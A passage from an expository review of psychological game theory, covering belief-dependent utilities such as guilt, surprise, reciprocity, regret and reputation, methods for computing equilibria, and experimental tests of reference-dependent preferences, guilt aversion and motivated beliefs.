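No fixed utilities for the two gifts can reproduce this. If flowers have the higher utility, she sends flowers. If the utilities are equal, she is indifferent, but sending flowers for certain is still an equilibrium. An ordinary game with a finite list of options and only one active player always has an equilibrium in which that player makes a definite choice. The surprise game doesn't, because expecting either action makes the other one better. The agent with an allowance for small disappointments had no definite plan for the same reason.

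Belief-dependent utility can also produce several equilibria when only one player faces a real decision. In another 1989 example, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues work through, player 1 submits a proposal that goes to player 2 or player 3 with equal chance. Let *c* be the chance of acceptance that player 1 expects. Player 1 gets 1 + 2*c* if the proposal is accepted and −8*c* if it is rejected. Player 2 gets 1 for rejecting and 6*c* for accepting, because she likes to accept proposals from confident people. Player 3 always prefers to reject.

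Player 2 therefore accepts if she thinks *c* is above 1/6. Since the proposal reaches her only half the time, a correct belief means that *c* is half her probability of accepting. There are three equilibria:

| Player 2's probability of accepting | *c* | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility | Player 3's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | −0.89 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
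| 1 | 1/2 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Player 1 makes no decisions, but his confidence determines what player 2 does. He is worst off when he is most confident, because half of his proposals still go to player 3.

### Guilt in a trust game

Ann can stay out of a deal with Bob, which gives them 5 each, or trust him. If she trusts him, he can share, which gives them 10 each, or grab, which gives her 0 and him 14. If Bob cares only about money, he grabs, so Ann stays out.

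Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula subtracts guilt from Bob's utility. His guilt is a weight *g* times Ann's disappointment, which is the amount by which her payoff falls short of what she initially expected. If she expected *E*, grabbing is worth 14 − *gE* to him and sharing is worth 10, so he shares if *gE* is greater than 4.

Bob can't see *E*, but he can infer a lower bound on it from Ann's choice to trust him. She could have had 5 by keeping out, so if she is rational, she must have expected at least 5. Grabbing would therefore bring him guilt of at least 5*g*. If *g* exceeds 0.8, this is more than the 4 he would gain, so he shares. If Ann can follow this reasoning, she trusts him and expects 10. Dufwenberg called this psychological forward induction.

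The argument depends on Ann having a choice. *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games* (Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg, 2019) describes a simpler game in which Bob either takes $4 or splits it evenly with Ann, who can do nothing. If she gives probability *β* to an even split, she expects 2*β* dollars. Taking is worth 4 − 2*gβ* to Bob and sharing is worth 2, so he shares if *gβ* is greater than 1. With *g* = 3, he does whichever of the two everyone expects. He may still take the money however large *g* is, because Ann can't be disappointed if she expects nothing.

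In the trust game, the result also depends on how Bob explains an action he didn't expect. Suppose Ann plans to keep out because she thinks Bob would grab, but she then trusts him. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's 2009 framework assumes that people always do what they planned. Bob must then conclude that Ann planned to trust him while expecting him to grab, which means that she expected a payoff of 0. He therefore feels no guilt about grabbing, so distrust can persist however large *g* is.

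The 2019 framework separates plans from actions, so Bob can treat Ann's trust as a slip and conclude that she had planned to keep out and expected 5. Grabbing then brings guilt of 5*g*. When *g* exceeds 0.8, he therefore shares, and distrust no longer sustains itself. When *g* is between 0.4 and 0.8, trust and distrust can each sustain themselves under either framework.

A promise can help in that range. If Bob promises to share and Ann believes him, she expects 10, and he would feel guilt of 10*g* if he grabbed. He keeps his promise if *g* is above 0.4. Gary Charness and Dufwenberg used this argument in 2006 to explain why communication can build trust. If Ann ignores the promise, neither her expectation nor his guilt changes.

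Guilt also gives people a reason to influence each other's expectations. Ann gains by convincing Bob that she expects a lot, and Bob gains by keeping her expectations low. Carsten Nielsen and Alexander Sebald give the example of a student whose exam falls on the morning after a friend's birthday party. She could take the exam two weeks later, but the friend doesn't know this. If he never finds out, he won't expect her to come and she won't feel guilty, so she has a reason not to tell him.

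The formula also counts unreasonable expectations, so it predicts that a passenger would feel guilty for keeping any of her money if the driver expected her whole wallet. Battigalli and Dufwenberg admit that she might instead find him obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing. A designer who uses a guilt term should therefore consider limiting which expectations count.

### Kindness and the options nobody uses

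Reciprocity, the wish to return kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness, can also make Bob share. In the version that Battigalli and Dufwenberg present, Ann's kindness to Bob is the payoff she expects him to get from her choice, minus the midpoint between the lowest and highest payoffs she thinks she could have given him. Bob's kindness to Ann is defined the same way. His utility is his own payoff plus a weight times the product of the two kindnesses, which is positive if both are kind or both are unkind.

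Let *q* be Ann's probability that Bob will share. If she trusts him, she expects him to get 14 − 4*q*, compared with 5 if she keeps out. Her kindness is half the difference, 4.5 − 2*q*, which falls from 4.5 if she is sure he will grab to 2.5 if she is sure he will share. The more she expects him to share, the less generous her trust is, and the weaker his reason to reciprocate. Guilt has the opposite effect, because a higher *q* means she expects more for herself, so he would feel guiltier about grabbing. Someone who knows only that Bob shared can't tell which motive he had, but the two motives predict different responses to a change in *q*.

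Kindness also depends on options that nobody would choose. Suppose a proposer can offer a fair split, which gives each player 5, or a greedy one, which gives 9 to the proposer and 1 to the responder. If the responder is sure to accept, the midpoint between the responder's highest and lowest payoffs is 3, and the greedy offer has a kindness of −2. If the proposer can also set off a bomb that leaves both players with −100, the midpoint falls to −47.5 and the kindness of the greedy offer rises to 48.5. To avoid this, Matthew Rabin, and later Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger, calculated the lowest payoff without options that hurt both players. Models of regret also have to specify which options count.

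Battigalli and colleagues distinguish motives that depend on the particular game from those that don't. Disappointment, anxiety and simple guilt depend only on outcomes and beliefs about outcomes, so a designer can attach the same formula to any game. Regret, reciprocity and anger also depend on the available actions or on what people intended. A designer who changes the rules has to check the formulas for these motives again, even if the payoffs players actually receive stay the same.

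### Rewards for a single agent as one-player games

An agent whose reward depends on its own beliefs is playing a psychological game with one player, in which chance makes any other moves. But the 1989 framework lets rewards depend only on a player's initial beliefs about the other players, so it can't represent many of these rewards. It excludes disappointment, which depends on the agent's own plan, and ego utility, which depends on an updated belief.

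The 2009 framework added updated beliefs, other players' beliefs and the player's own plan. The 2019 framework also separates plans from actions and explicitly represents time and personal traits. To keep the analysis manageable, it restricts the beliefs in the utility formula to first-order ones, which can be any player's. Bob still needs a second-order belief to estimate what Ann expects, but he uses it as a weight outside the utility formula.

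| Term | Beliefs that enter the utility | Framework it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, all results shown | None | Ordinary game |
| Surprise, or guilt toward a taxi driver | The player's initial estimate of what the other person expects | 1989 |
| Guilt in the trust game | The truster's initial expectation, which the other player infers from her trust | 2009 or 2019 |
| Disappointment and gain-loss utility | The agent's earlier expectation, including its own plan | 2009 or 2019 |
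| Anxiety | The agent's belief while it waits, including any plan it still has to carry out | 2009 or 2019, with the waiting period explicit in 2019 |
| Ego utility | The agent's updated belief about its ability | 2009 or 2019, with ability explicit in 2019 |
| Concern for reputation | An observer's updated belief | 2009 or 2019 |
| Reciprocity | Both players' beliefs, updated during play | 2009 or 2019 |
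| Regret about other players' unseen choices | The agent's belief after play about what they would have done | 2009 or 2019 |
| Guilt from being blamed | The other player's belief about what the agent expected to cause | 2009 |

The formula in the last row uses beliefs of a higher order than the 2019 framework allows in a utility function. Someone who feels this kind of guilt cares whether another person thinks he knowingly let her down. The letdown depends on what she expected, so the formula contains a belief about a belief about a belief.

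Own-plan dependence can produce implausible behaviour when several people interact. Suppose Ann can end a game with 1 for each player or let Bob choose between 2 each and 0 each. Bob tries to hurt Ann when he is disappointed. He expects her to end the game, but plans to choose 0 each if she doesn't. When she lets him choose, his plan would give him 0 instead of the 1 he expected, so he is disappointed and chooses 0 each to hurt her, although he could have had 2.

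Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Alec Smith avoid this in their theory of anger. They define frustration as what a player initially expected minus the most he can still expect to get, or zero if the difference is negative. Bob expected 1 and can still get 2, so he isn't frustrated and chooses the outcome that gives each player 2. This definition matters for any reward in which a shortfall triggers a reaction, because otherwise the planned reaction can cause the shortfall.

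### Regret about a choice nobody made

In the earlier game, the first player can stay, which gives both players 5, or reach, which lets the second player decide whether he gets 1 and she gets 9, or the reverse. If he stays, she never makes that choice and he can't find out what it would have been, so his regret depends on what he believes she would have chosen.

Suppose he believes there is a probability *p* that she would have left him with 1. If he works out the shortfall from staying for each possible result and averages them by probability, he gets 4(1 − *p*), because he missed a further 4 with probability 1 − *p*. If he compares his 5 with the average payoff from reaching, his shortfall is 4 − 8*p*, or zero when this is negative. At *p* = 0.5, the first rule gives a shortfall of 2 and the second gives 0.

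An analyst has to work out what she would have done to find *p*, so his regret depends on her motives even though she never had to act on them. If she cares only about money, *p* is 1 and he has nothing to regret. If she also cares about reciprocity, her choice depends on whether his reaching is kind, which it is only if he expected her to keep the 9. With a reciprocity weight of 1, she wants to give him the 9 if he was sure she would keep it, and to keep it if he was sure she would give it to him. The two choices are equally good for her when *p* = 0.75, and his average shortfall from staying is then 1.

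### What an observer learns after play

The die-roll game shows that information arriving after the last choice can change how people play, although it never matters in an ordinary game. A person rolls a die in private and reports the result. She receives the number she reports, except that a six pays zero. An observer sees the report but not the roll, and has nothing to decide.

In the model that Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe, her utility is

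report − *w* × the observer's estimate of how much she overstated the roll.

She minds looking like a liar but doesn't mind lying itself. If the observer expects honesty, a report of 5 arouses no suspicion, so she reports 5 whatever she rolled. If the observer expects everyone to report 5, the average overstatement is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/6 = 2.5, so a report of 5 is worth 5 − 2.5*w*. A report of 0 can't be an overstatement, so it is worth 0, which is better once *w* exceeds 2. Above that weight, neither complete honesty nor always reporting 5 is an equilibrium, so people lie, but not as much as they could.

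The effect is easy to calculate in a version with two equally likely results, 0 and 1. Suppose people who roll 1 always report it. The table shows what people who roll 0 do in equilibrium.

| Weight *w* | Observer sees only the report | Observer later sees the roll too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Report 1 | Report 1 |
| 1.5 | Report 1 | Report 0 |
| 3 | Report 1 half the time | Report 0 |

Suppose the weight *w* is 3 and half of those who roll 0 report 1. A third of all reports of 1 are then lies, so reporting 1 is worth 1 − 3 × 1/3 = 0, the same as reporting 0. If the observer will see the roll, a lie is worth 1 − *w*, so any weight above 1 makes people honest. The observer can't punish anyone in either case.

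Douglas Bernheim's 1994 model of conformity has the same feature. In a simple version, people's favourite brightness of clothing, *t*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and 1 is fashionable. A person who wears brightness *c* loses (*t* − *c*)² from not wearing her favourite, plus the square of the distance between 1 and what others think her favourite is. People wear what they like if everyone's taste eventually becomes known, but everyone may wear 1 if tastes stay hidden.

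That equilibrium depends on what people would conclude if someone dressed differently. If they would assume her favourite is 0 or 2, she would lose 1 in reputation, so even someone whose favourite is 0 would gain nothing by wearing it. If they would still assume her favourite is 1, she would wear what she liked. Since nobody dresses differently in this equilibrium, observation can't show which assumption is right.

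Hidden information can make complete trust self-defeating. Suppose that when Bob shares in the trust game, Ann gets 12 with probability 5/6 and 0 otherwise. If he grabs, she always gets 0. She never learns why she got 0. If Bob cares only about her actual disappointment, he may still share. But if he cares only about being blamed and she is certain that he will share, she will attribute a payoff of 0 to bad luck, so he grabs because she won't blame him. If she learned what he chose, he would again have a reason to share.

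### Is a separate theory necessary?

Some economists argue that psychological games are unnecessary because one can rewrite them as ordinary games. In the die-roll game, the observer could report an estimate of the overstatement and lose utility equal to the square of his error. His best report is the average overstatement he expects. If the roller's utility depends on this report instead of his belief, each player's utility is a fixed function of the roll and the two reports. If she believes he will report rationally, the new game has the same solution.

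The flowers-or-chocolates example can also be rewritten as an ordinary game in which the man guesses which gift is coming and is rewarded for being right. He then wants to match the woman's choice, and she wants to avoid a match. This game is called matching pennies, and in its only equilibrium both players choose at random with equal probability. The claim that no ordinary utilities can reproduce the example therefore depends on the man having no choice to make.

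Battigalli and Dufwenberg reply that this confuses a mathematical device with the real situation, in which the observer does nothing. They add that nobody has shown how to convert every interesting psychological game. The only published attempt they know of, by Van Kolpin in 1992, covers the 1989 games and relies on assumptions they consider too convoluted to be practical. They also point out that the opposite substitution can be useful, since a modeller can use a concern for reputation as shorthand for repeated dealings between people who care only about material payoffs.

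An equivalent ordinary game, when one exists, works well for calculating an equilibrium but is a less reliable guide to building a real system. In the die-roll game, somebody would have to know the roll to score the observer's report. If the observer could work out the roll from his score, he would know who had lied, and people would behave as they do when he sees the roll. The payment therefore preserves the original game only if he learns nothing about the roll from it.

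*Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2016) shows more precisely where standard methods stop working. A Bayesian game is an ordinary game in which players may be unsure about facts, such as each other's tastes. It can represent some belief-dependent preferences. In the paper's example, a student must answer a yes-or-no question or pass. A right answer is worth 5 and passing is worth −2. A wrong answer is worth −5 if her classmate doesn't know the answer, but −15 if he does, because she is more embarrassed. If she has no idea of the answer, guessing is worth 0 on average in the first case and −5 in the second, so she guesses only if she thinks her classmate doesn't know either.

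This works because the classmate's belief is about a fact that is already in the model. A wish to surprise someone depends on that person's belief about the player's strategy, and the standard model doesn't include strategies among those facts. Bjorndahl and colleagues add an intended strategy for each player and require it to match the actual strategy in equilibrium. They prove that the equilibria of the 1989 games are a special case of theirs. The intended strategy can also serve as a reference point, so the same method covers Kőszegi and Rabin's gains and losses. This partly supports both sides, since the standard version is not enough but a small extension of familiar methods is.

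Another objection is that choices alone can't reveal the weights in these utilities. When Bob shares, an observer learns only that *gE* is at least 4. Bob may have *g* = 0.5 and think Ann expected 10, or have *g* = 1 and think she expected 5. Battigalli and Dufwenberg agree that some psychological utilities may be impossible to identify from choices, but they don't consider this a serious problem, because well-designed experiments can still contradict the theory's predictions. Other critics say the theory can explain anything. Battigalli and Dufwenberg reply that it is a language for building models, like ordinary game theory, and that each model makes its own predictions.

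Battigalli and colleagues are more critical of the usual assumption that everyone's beliefs are correct. People who play once have had no chance to learn what others expect, and even repeated play may never reveal the evidence that would correct a mistake. They therefore also analyse rationalizability, which keeps only the actions that remain after players reason about each other's rationality, and self-confirming equilibrium, in which beliefs need only fit what players observe. For example, if Ann always stays out because she wrongly thinks Bob would grab, she never sees evidence against her belief.

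### Finding equilibria by computer

Kwiatkowska and colleagues have added psychological games to PRISM-games, a program that checks the behaviour of systems with several agents. They knew of no earlier software that could compute psychological equilibria. One of their aims is to help autonomous systems interact safely with people, and their examples include human behaviour in traffic.

For games in which everyone acts once, the program tries each combination of actions that the players might use with positive probability and searches for probabilities that make those actions best choices. In the proposal example, let *p* be player 2's probability of accepting. If she ever accepts, accepting must be at least as good as rejecting, which requires 3*p* ≥ 1. If she ever rejects, the reverse must hold, so 3*p* ≤ 1. Only 0, 1/3 and 1 meet these conditions, as in the earlier table.

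Larger games are harder to solve. In an ordinary two-player game, the expected utility of an action is a linear function of the other player's probabilities. In a psychological game, the utilities themselves contain probabilities, so calculating expected utility involves multiplying probabilities together, and solving the game requires nonlinear optimisation.

When there are several equilibria, the program looks for one with the highest total utility, but more than one can have that total. In the proposal example, the total is 1 whether player 2 always accepts or always rejects, although player 1 gets −1 in one case and 0 in the other.

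For games with several stages, Kwiatkowska and colleagues assume that each stage's rewards depend only on beliefs about the actions at that stage, so the program can work backward from a fixed final step. Guilt in the trust game doesn't fit this assumption, because Bob compares Ann's final payoff with what she expected before she made her own choice. A user would need a different method for that reward, or would have to guess the initial expectation and check it, as with disappointment.

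### Utility that depends on descriptions

Computers and people may both find it easier to work with a few levels of belief than with exact probabilities. In *Language-based Games*, Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2013) define utility over descriptions of a situation, made up of statements such as "Bob proposes" and "Alice believes that Bob will propose". The designer chooses which statements the language contains, and a player can prefer one situation to another only if the language can express the difference between them. A language with only statements about actions gives an ordinary game, which becomes a psychological game when statements about beliefs are added.

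In the main example, Bob wants his marriage proposal to surprise Alice. His utility is 1 if he proposes and she doesn't expect it, or if he doesn't propose and she does expect it. Otherwise it is 0. This has the same structure as the flowers-or-chocolates problem. If his utility varied smoothly with the probability Alice assigns to a proposal, he could propose with probability one half.

The result changes if "believes" means being certain. If Bob is sure to propose and Alice's belief is correct, she is certain that he will, so he would rather not. If there is any chance that he won't propose, she isn't certain, so he would rather propose. The game therefore has no equilibrium, whatever probability Bob gives to proposing, because Alice's belief jumps from "doesn't expect it" to "expects it" only when he is sure to propose. Bjorndahl and colleagues show that such games can lack a Nash equilibrium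 but that, under mild conditions, players still have rationalizable strategies. Both of Bob's choices are rationalizable, since each is best for some belief about what Alice expects. A designer who replaces a smooth belief term with a threshold may therefore remove the only equilibrium.

A language can also distinguish between two descriptions of the same action. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews experiments in which wording affected people's choices even though the payoffs stayed the same. In one, people were more likely to turn down an offer when the option was called "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it was called "reducing the proposer's payoff". The researchers attributed the difference to people's views of what was morally right. Such results are evidence against utilities that depend only on money, but they don't show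 that utility depends on beliefs, because a person may dislike an action under one description regardless of what anyone expected.

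## Testing for belief-dependent motives in people

People who share in a trust game often say they thought their partner expected it. Guilt could explain this, but so could what psychologists call false consensus, the tendency to assume that others are like oneself. A generous person may think sharing is normal, so she believes her partner is counting on it. Her generosity then produces both the belief and the choice, and the belief doesn't affect the choice.

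To show that a reward depends on beliefs, an experimenter has to keep the material payoffs fixed and change a belief that is irrelevant to which action pays more.

The simplest design is to ask people what they believe and compare their answers with what they do. This can show that beliefs and choices are correlated, but not which causes which. An experimenter can instead tell people what their partner expects. If partners were matched at random, that expectation is unrelated to the chooser's character, but the chooser may disbelieve the figure or take it as evidence of what is normal. A third design randomly assigns the odds of each outcome, and so what people should expect. The experimenter then has to assume that people's expectations follow the stated odds and that they don't read the odds as a hint.

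### Working for a payment that may not come

In *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011) had 120 students count the zeros in tables of 150 ones and zeros. Students earned 20 cents for each correct table and could stop at any time within an hour. Before starting, each student picked one of two closed envelopes. One contained a card for the money earned by counting, and the other a card for a fixed payment, which was 3 euros for half of the students and 7 euros for the rest. Students opened their envelopes only after they stopped counting.

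One more table therefore added 10 cents to a student's average pay, whatever the fixed payment was. If she cares only about money and effort, and values them separately, the fixed payment shouldn't affect when she stops. But suppose she also feels gains and losses relative to what she expected, weighting gains by 1 and losses by 2. While her earnings are below the fixed payment, another table also reduces the loss she would feel on drawing the earnings card, so it is worth 15 cents to her. Once they are above it, another table adds to the loss she would feel on drawing the other card, so it is worth only 5 cents. If she needs between 5 and 15 cents to make counting a table worth the effort, she stops when her earnings equal the fixed payment.

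The students stopped at an average of 7.37 euros when the fixed payment was 3 euros and at 9.22 euros, 25% higher, when it was 7. Their stopping points also clustered at the amount of the fixed payment, as the theory predicted. When the payment was 3 euros, 15.0% stopped at exactly 3 euros and 3.3% at exactly 7. When it was 7 euros, 1.7% stopped at exactly 3 and 16.7% at exactly 7.

Abeler and colleagues ran two further versions, with 60 students each, to check whether students had stopped at 3 euros because the instructions kept mentioning that number. In one, the cards read "5 euros plus acquired earnings" and "8 euros", so earning 3 euros still removed any possible loss, but the number 3 never appeared. 13.3% of students stopped at 3 euros. In the other, the second card added 3 euros to the student's earnings instead of replacing them. The number was as prominent as before, but stopping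 there no longer prevented a loss, and only 3.3% did so.

These checks make it unlikely that the students were simply drawn to the number. They don't fully answer an objection by Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster, who pointed out that the students didn't know the fixed payment had been set by chance. A student offered 7 euros might have taken it as a sign of how much work the experimenter expected. Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, also reports that Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 with a larger sample of 318 people and found a main effect that was 36% as large as the original and not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

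Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017), in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, tested the theory with a wider range of payments. In three of their nine treatments, a person who wasn't paid for her tables got either 14 dollars or nothing. The overall chance of getting the 14 dollars was 1/8, 2/8 or 3/8. All three groups saw the same two amounts, so they could not take different hints from the amounts.

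If people follow their preferred personal equilibrium, or if their expectations adjust to their choice, effort should rise with the chance of getting the 14 dollars. But effort fell sharply between 1/8 and 2/8, then recovered to slightly above its first level. This is also evidence against the standard model, in which the chance should make no difference. The results are compatible with personal equilibrium alone, but only because so many levels of effort are optimal once a person expects them that the theory rules out very little.

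### Keeping a mug

Another set of experiments concerns the endowment effect, people's tendency to keep what they have been given. One explanation is that people who are given a mug, for example, expect to keep it, so giving it up feels like a loss. If this explanation is right, people who expected to be able to trade the mug should be more willing to part with it.

In 2011, Ericson and Fuster tested whether people are more likely to keep an item when they expect to keep it. They gave 45 people a mug each and tossed a coin in front of them to decide whether they would have a 10% or a 90% chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen. Of those with the low chance, 77% chose to keep the mug, compared with 43% of those with the high chance. In an earlier version with 63 people, nobody explained that the chance was random, and the result was reversed: 38% kept the mug at the low chance and 71%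 at the high one. People may have thought that a mug they were rarely allowed to trade was the worse item.

The 34-percentage-point difference is also larger than one would expect from the formula. With weights of 1 on gains and 3 on losses, a person following her preferred personal equilibrium keeps the mug if it is worth at least half as much to her as the pen when the chance is low, and at least two thirds as much when the chance is high. Only people who value the mug between these limits should behave differently, so about a third of the participants would have to fall in that narrow range. With only 45 people, luck could account for part of the difference.

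Heffetz and List (2014), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, treated the two items symmetrically by tossing a coin to assign each person a mug or a pen. They again varied the chance of being allowed to swap. Across three experiments with 560 people, those with more reason to expect to keep their item were, if anything, slightly less attached to it. The difference was mostly not statistically significant, but the results were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as 34 points.

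Heffetz suspected that the participants had understood the odds without getting used to them. Ericson and Fuster had explained the odds aloud, in writing and with pictures, whereas Heffetz and List had used only written instructions. In two new experiments with 480 people, Heffetz had participants roll a die repeatedly and colour a square for each result. For some, the colours matched the real odds of being allowed to swap (1/6 or 5/6), while for others they showed only whether the roll was odd or even. The table combines these results with those of comparable groups from the 2014 study, 822 people in all, and shows the endowment effect, measured as how much more often people chose an item if the coin had assigned it to them.

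| What participants practised | Swap unlikely | Swap likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or irrelevant odds | 7 points | 21 points |
| The relevant odds | 20 points | 2 points |

People became more attached to an item they expected to keep only after relevant practice; without it, the pattern ran against the theory. The difference between the two rows is statistically suggestive (p = 0.02), and Heffetz describes the die-rolling task as an exploration of ideas, so the result needs an independent replication. It is better evidence that expectations play a role than that the formula is right. With weights of 1 and 3, the preferred personal equilibrium is the same at odds of 1/6 and 5/6, so the endowment effect shouldn't have changed between them.

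Heffetz added practice on similar tasks to the table-counting design in two studies, with 127 and 120 people, and found no significant difference in effort between high and low expectations. Smith (2018), in *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, also found no effect when he used a lottery to set people's expectations and then measured how much they valued an item.

### When some people prefer gains

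All these tests assumed that everyone dislikes losses more than they like equal gains. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, dropped this assumption. In each of two experiments, they first estimated how heavily each person weighed losses relative to gains, then either changed that person's expectations or compared groups with different expectations.

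In the effort experiment, 500 people chose how many rows of blurred Greek text to transcribe. There was a 50% chance that they would be paid 20 cents a row. Otherwise, they got a fixed payment, which was very likely to be nothing in one condition and 20 dollars in the other. In the exchange experiment, 1,024 people had an object and said whether they wanted to swap it. Their choice was final in one condition, but in the other there was a 50% chance that they would have to swap regardless of their choice.

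The table shows the theory's predictions if expectations adjust to the choice. The weight on gains is 1. The effort columns apply when a person earns between zero and 20 dollars from transcribing.

| Weight on losses | One more row is worth, if the fixed payment is probably nothing | One more row is worth, if it is probably 20 dollars | Tries to keep an object if it is worth at least, with no forced swaps | The same, with forced swaps half the time |
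|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 cents | 8 cents | 1 × the other object | 0.6 × the other object |
| 1 | 10 cents | 10 cents | 1 × the other object | 1 × the other object |
| 1.5 | 8 cents | 12 cents | 1 × the other object | 1.67 × the other object |

A person who gives more weight to losses than to gains becomes more willing to swap an object when she might be forced to swap it anyway, because asking to swap guarantees the result, while trying to keep the object leaves her unsure what she will get. Someone who gives more weight to gains likes that uncertainty and becomes less willing to swap. In a group with both kinds of people, these responses can cancel out.

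Under the preferred estimates, about a quarter of the participants in each experiment gave more weight to gains than to losses. Average effort was about 26% higher when the fixed payment was probably 20 dollars. In the exchange experiment, 38% of people chose to swap when their choice was final, and forced swaps made no difference on average. But the effect of forced swaps on the chance of choosing to swap rose by 22 percentage points for each extra unit of weight on losses. An analyst who looked only at the average would have concluded that expectations didn't matter.

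The exchange result is strong evidence because the experimenters estimated each person's weight with one pair of objects and tested it with another, so a liking for the first object can't explain choices about the second pair. The first 607 people took part in 2015 without a preregistered plan, but the main results also held in a preregistered replication with 417 people in 2018.

The formula predicts the details less well. In the effort experiment, even people who gave more weight to gains worked slightly harder on average when the fixed payment was likely to be high, although the theory predicts they would work less. In the exchange experiment, the formula predicts that forced swaps make people more willing to swap once their weight on losses passes 1, but the change came at about 1.5. When choices were final, people with a higher weight on losses were less willing to swap, which personal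 equilibrium allows for but the version in the table doesn't.

The weights may not be a stable trait either. A separate measure based on lottery choices correlated only weakly (0.09) with the effort-based measure and didn't predict how people responded to the change in expectations. A designer therefore can't assume that a weight estimated from gambles will apply to work. Campos-Mercade and colleagues accept that the theory may omit other influences, such as attention, anchoring or attachment to the status quo.

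Differences between people could explain why Heffetz and List found no average effect, and small samples could explain why some early effects later shrank. Neither explains as easily why Gneezy and colleagues found that effort fell and then recovered. If everyone had the average cost of effort estimated in the 2026 experiment, a mixture of the two kinds of people could produce a peak in effort at the middle probability, but not a dip.

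The way people first think about a problem may also matter. März (2016), in *Framing, Expectations and Reference Points*, found that describing the same decision differently could change the reference point by changing when people first focused on the decision. Settling the matter would require a single experiment that measures each person's weight in advance, randomises the odds where participants can see it happen, and varies whether they get used to those odds. The data so far support some effect of expectations on choice, at least among people who dislike losses, but they don't establish Kőszegi and Rabin's formula or consistently favour one equilibrium concept.

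### Guilt and what other people expect

Research on guilt has run into the same problem of opposite responses. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) used a version of the trust game in which bad luck could leave Ann with nothing even if Bob shared. They asked people in Ann's role how many of those in Bob's role they expected to share, then asked those in Bob's role to guess the answers. People who shared guessed higher numbers than those who didn't. When those in Bob's role could send a message first, many promised to share, and both trust and sharing became more common.

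Guilt could explain these results, but false consensus would also make people who share give higher guesses, and people may keep promises simply because they dislike breaking their word. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), Christoph Vanberg separated guilt from this dislike by giving some people a new partner after the messages. If the new partner had received a promise from someone else, they had just as much reason to expect kind treatment. People tended to keep their own promises, but a promise someone else had made to their new partner had little effect on how they behaved. This result favours a dislike of breaking one's word over guilt about disappointing a partner.

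To address false consensus, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, asked people what they expected to receive and passed the answer to the partner who would decide. People didn't know their answers would be passed on, so they had no reason to exaggerate. If guilt were common and followed the formula, partners who learned that more was expected of them should have given more. The correlation between expectations and giving was close to zero in trust games and in dictator games, where one person divides a sum of money. This suggests that false consensus had produced much of the earlier correlation.

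People may respond to others' expectations even when the average response is zero. Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner (2015), in *Surprising Gifts*, asked each giver in a dictator game how much they would give at different levels of the recipient's expectation. Some gave more when the recipient expected more, as they would if they wanted to avoid guilt. Others gave less, which makes sense if they enjoy exceeding expectations, since the same gift is a better surprise to someone who expected little. The two groups' responses roughly cancelled out on average.

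In a trust game, reciprocity could have the same effect as a taste for surprising people, because under Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula, Bob has less reason to share the more Ann expects him to. Reciprocity can't explain behavior in the dictator game, because the recipient has done nothing kind or unkind.

Asking one person about many expectations may prompt her to think that her answers should vary, but that doesn't readily explain why people respond in opposite directions. Together, the experiments support including a belief-dependent term in some people's reward functions, because their choices change with what someone else expected. They don't support using the simple guilt formula with a positive weight for everyone. The evidence from promises is weaker support for guilt than it first seemed, because people may care about keeping their word whatever the other person expects.

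### Good and bad news about oneself

If people value a high opinion of themselves, they may respond more to good news than to bad. To test this, an experimenter has to know how much a person should change her mind. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that she scored in the top half on an intelligence test, and then receives a signal that is right three times in four. By Bayes' rule, her probability should rise to 0.75 after good news or fall to 0.25 after bad news. If it would rise only to 0.70 or fall only to 0.40, she gives too little weight to both signals, especially the bad one.

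Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, ranked people within small groups by intelligence and by attractiveness, then told each person how she ranked against randomly chosen members of the group. People responded to good news roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but gave too little weight to bad news. In *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022), Möbius, Niederle and colleagues gave people noisy signals about their performance on an intelligence test. Participants adjusted their beliefs too little after both good and bad news, and less after bad news than after good. These biases were much weaker in a comparison task where people's self-image wasn't at stake, which suggests they came from ego utility rather than a general difficulty with probabilities.

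Möbius and colleagues also found that less confident people were more likely to avoid information about their ability. Bénabou and Tirole's model, in which people use confidence to motivate themselves, predicts the opposite. The result therefore fits a direct concern for self-image better, although that account would still need an ego-utility function whose shape explains who avoids the information.

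Other researchers did not find the same asymmetry. Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018), in *Responsiveness to Feedback as a Personal Trait*, gave people repeated feedback on several cognitive tests. On average, people changed their beliefs too little, but they treated good and bad news alike. In *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, Coutts (2019) found that people gave more weight to bad news, even about events that had nothing to do with their self-image, so this bias can't be evidence of ego utility. These conflicting results make asymmetric updating a poor basis for a general formula.

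People may instead accept bad news at first and forget it later. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave people feedback on an intelligence test and measured their beliefs either soon afterwards or about a month later. Bad feedback clearly changed beliefs at first, but much of this effect had faded after a month, while the effect of good feedback lasted. People also remembered bad feedback less accurately. This resembles Bénabou and Tirole's account of forgetting, and it could explain why studies that measure beliefs immediately often find no asymmetry between good and bad news. People remembered more when correct recall earned a larger reward, so they hadn't forgotten all the bad feedback. The data support the idea that people are motivated to protect a favourable self-image, but many formulas for ego utility would predict the same selective memory.

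### Wishful thinking about a shock

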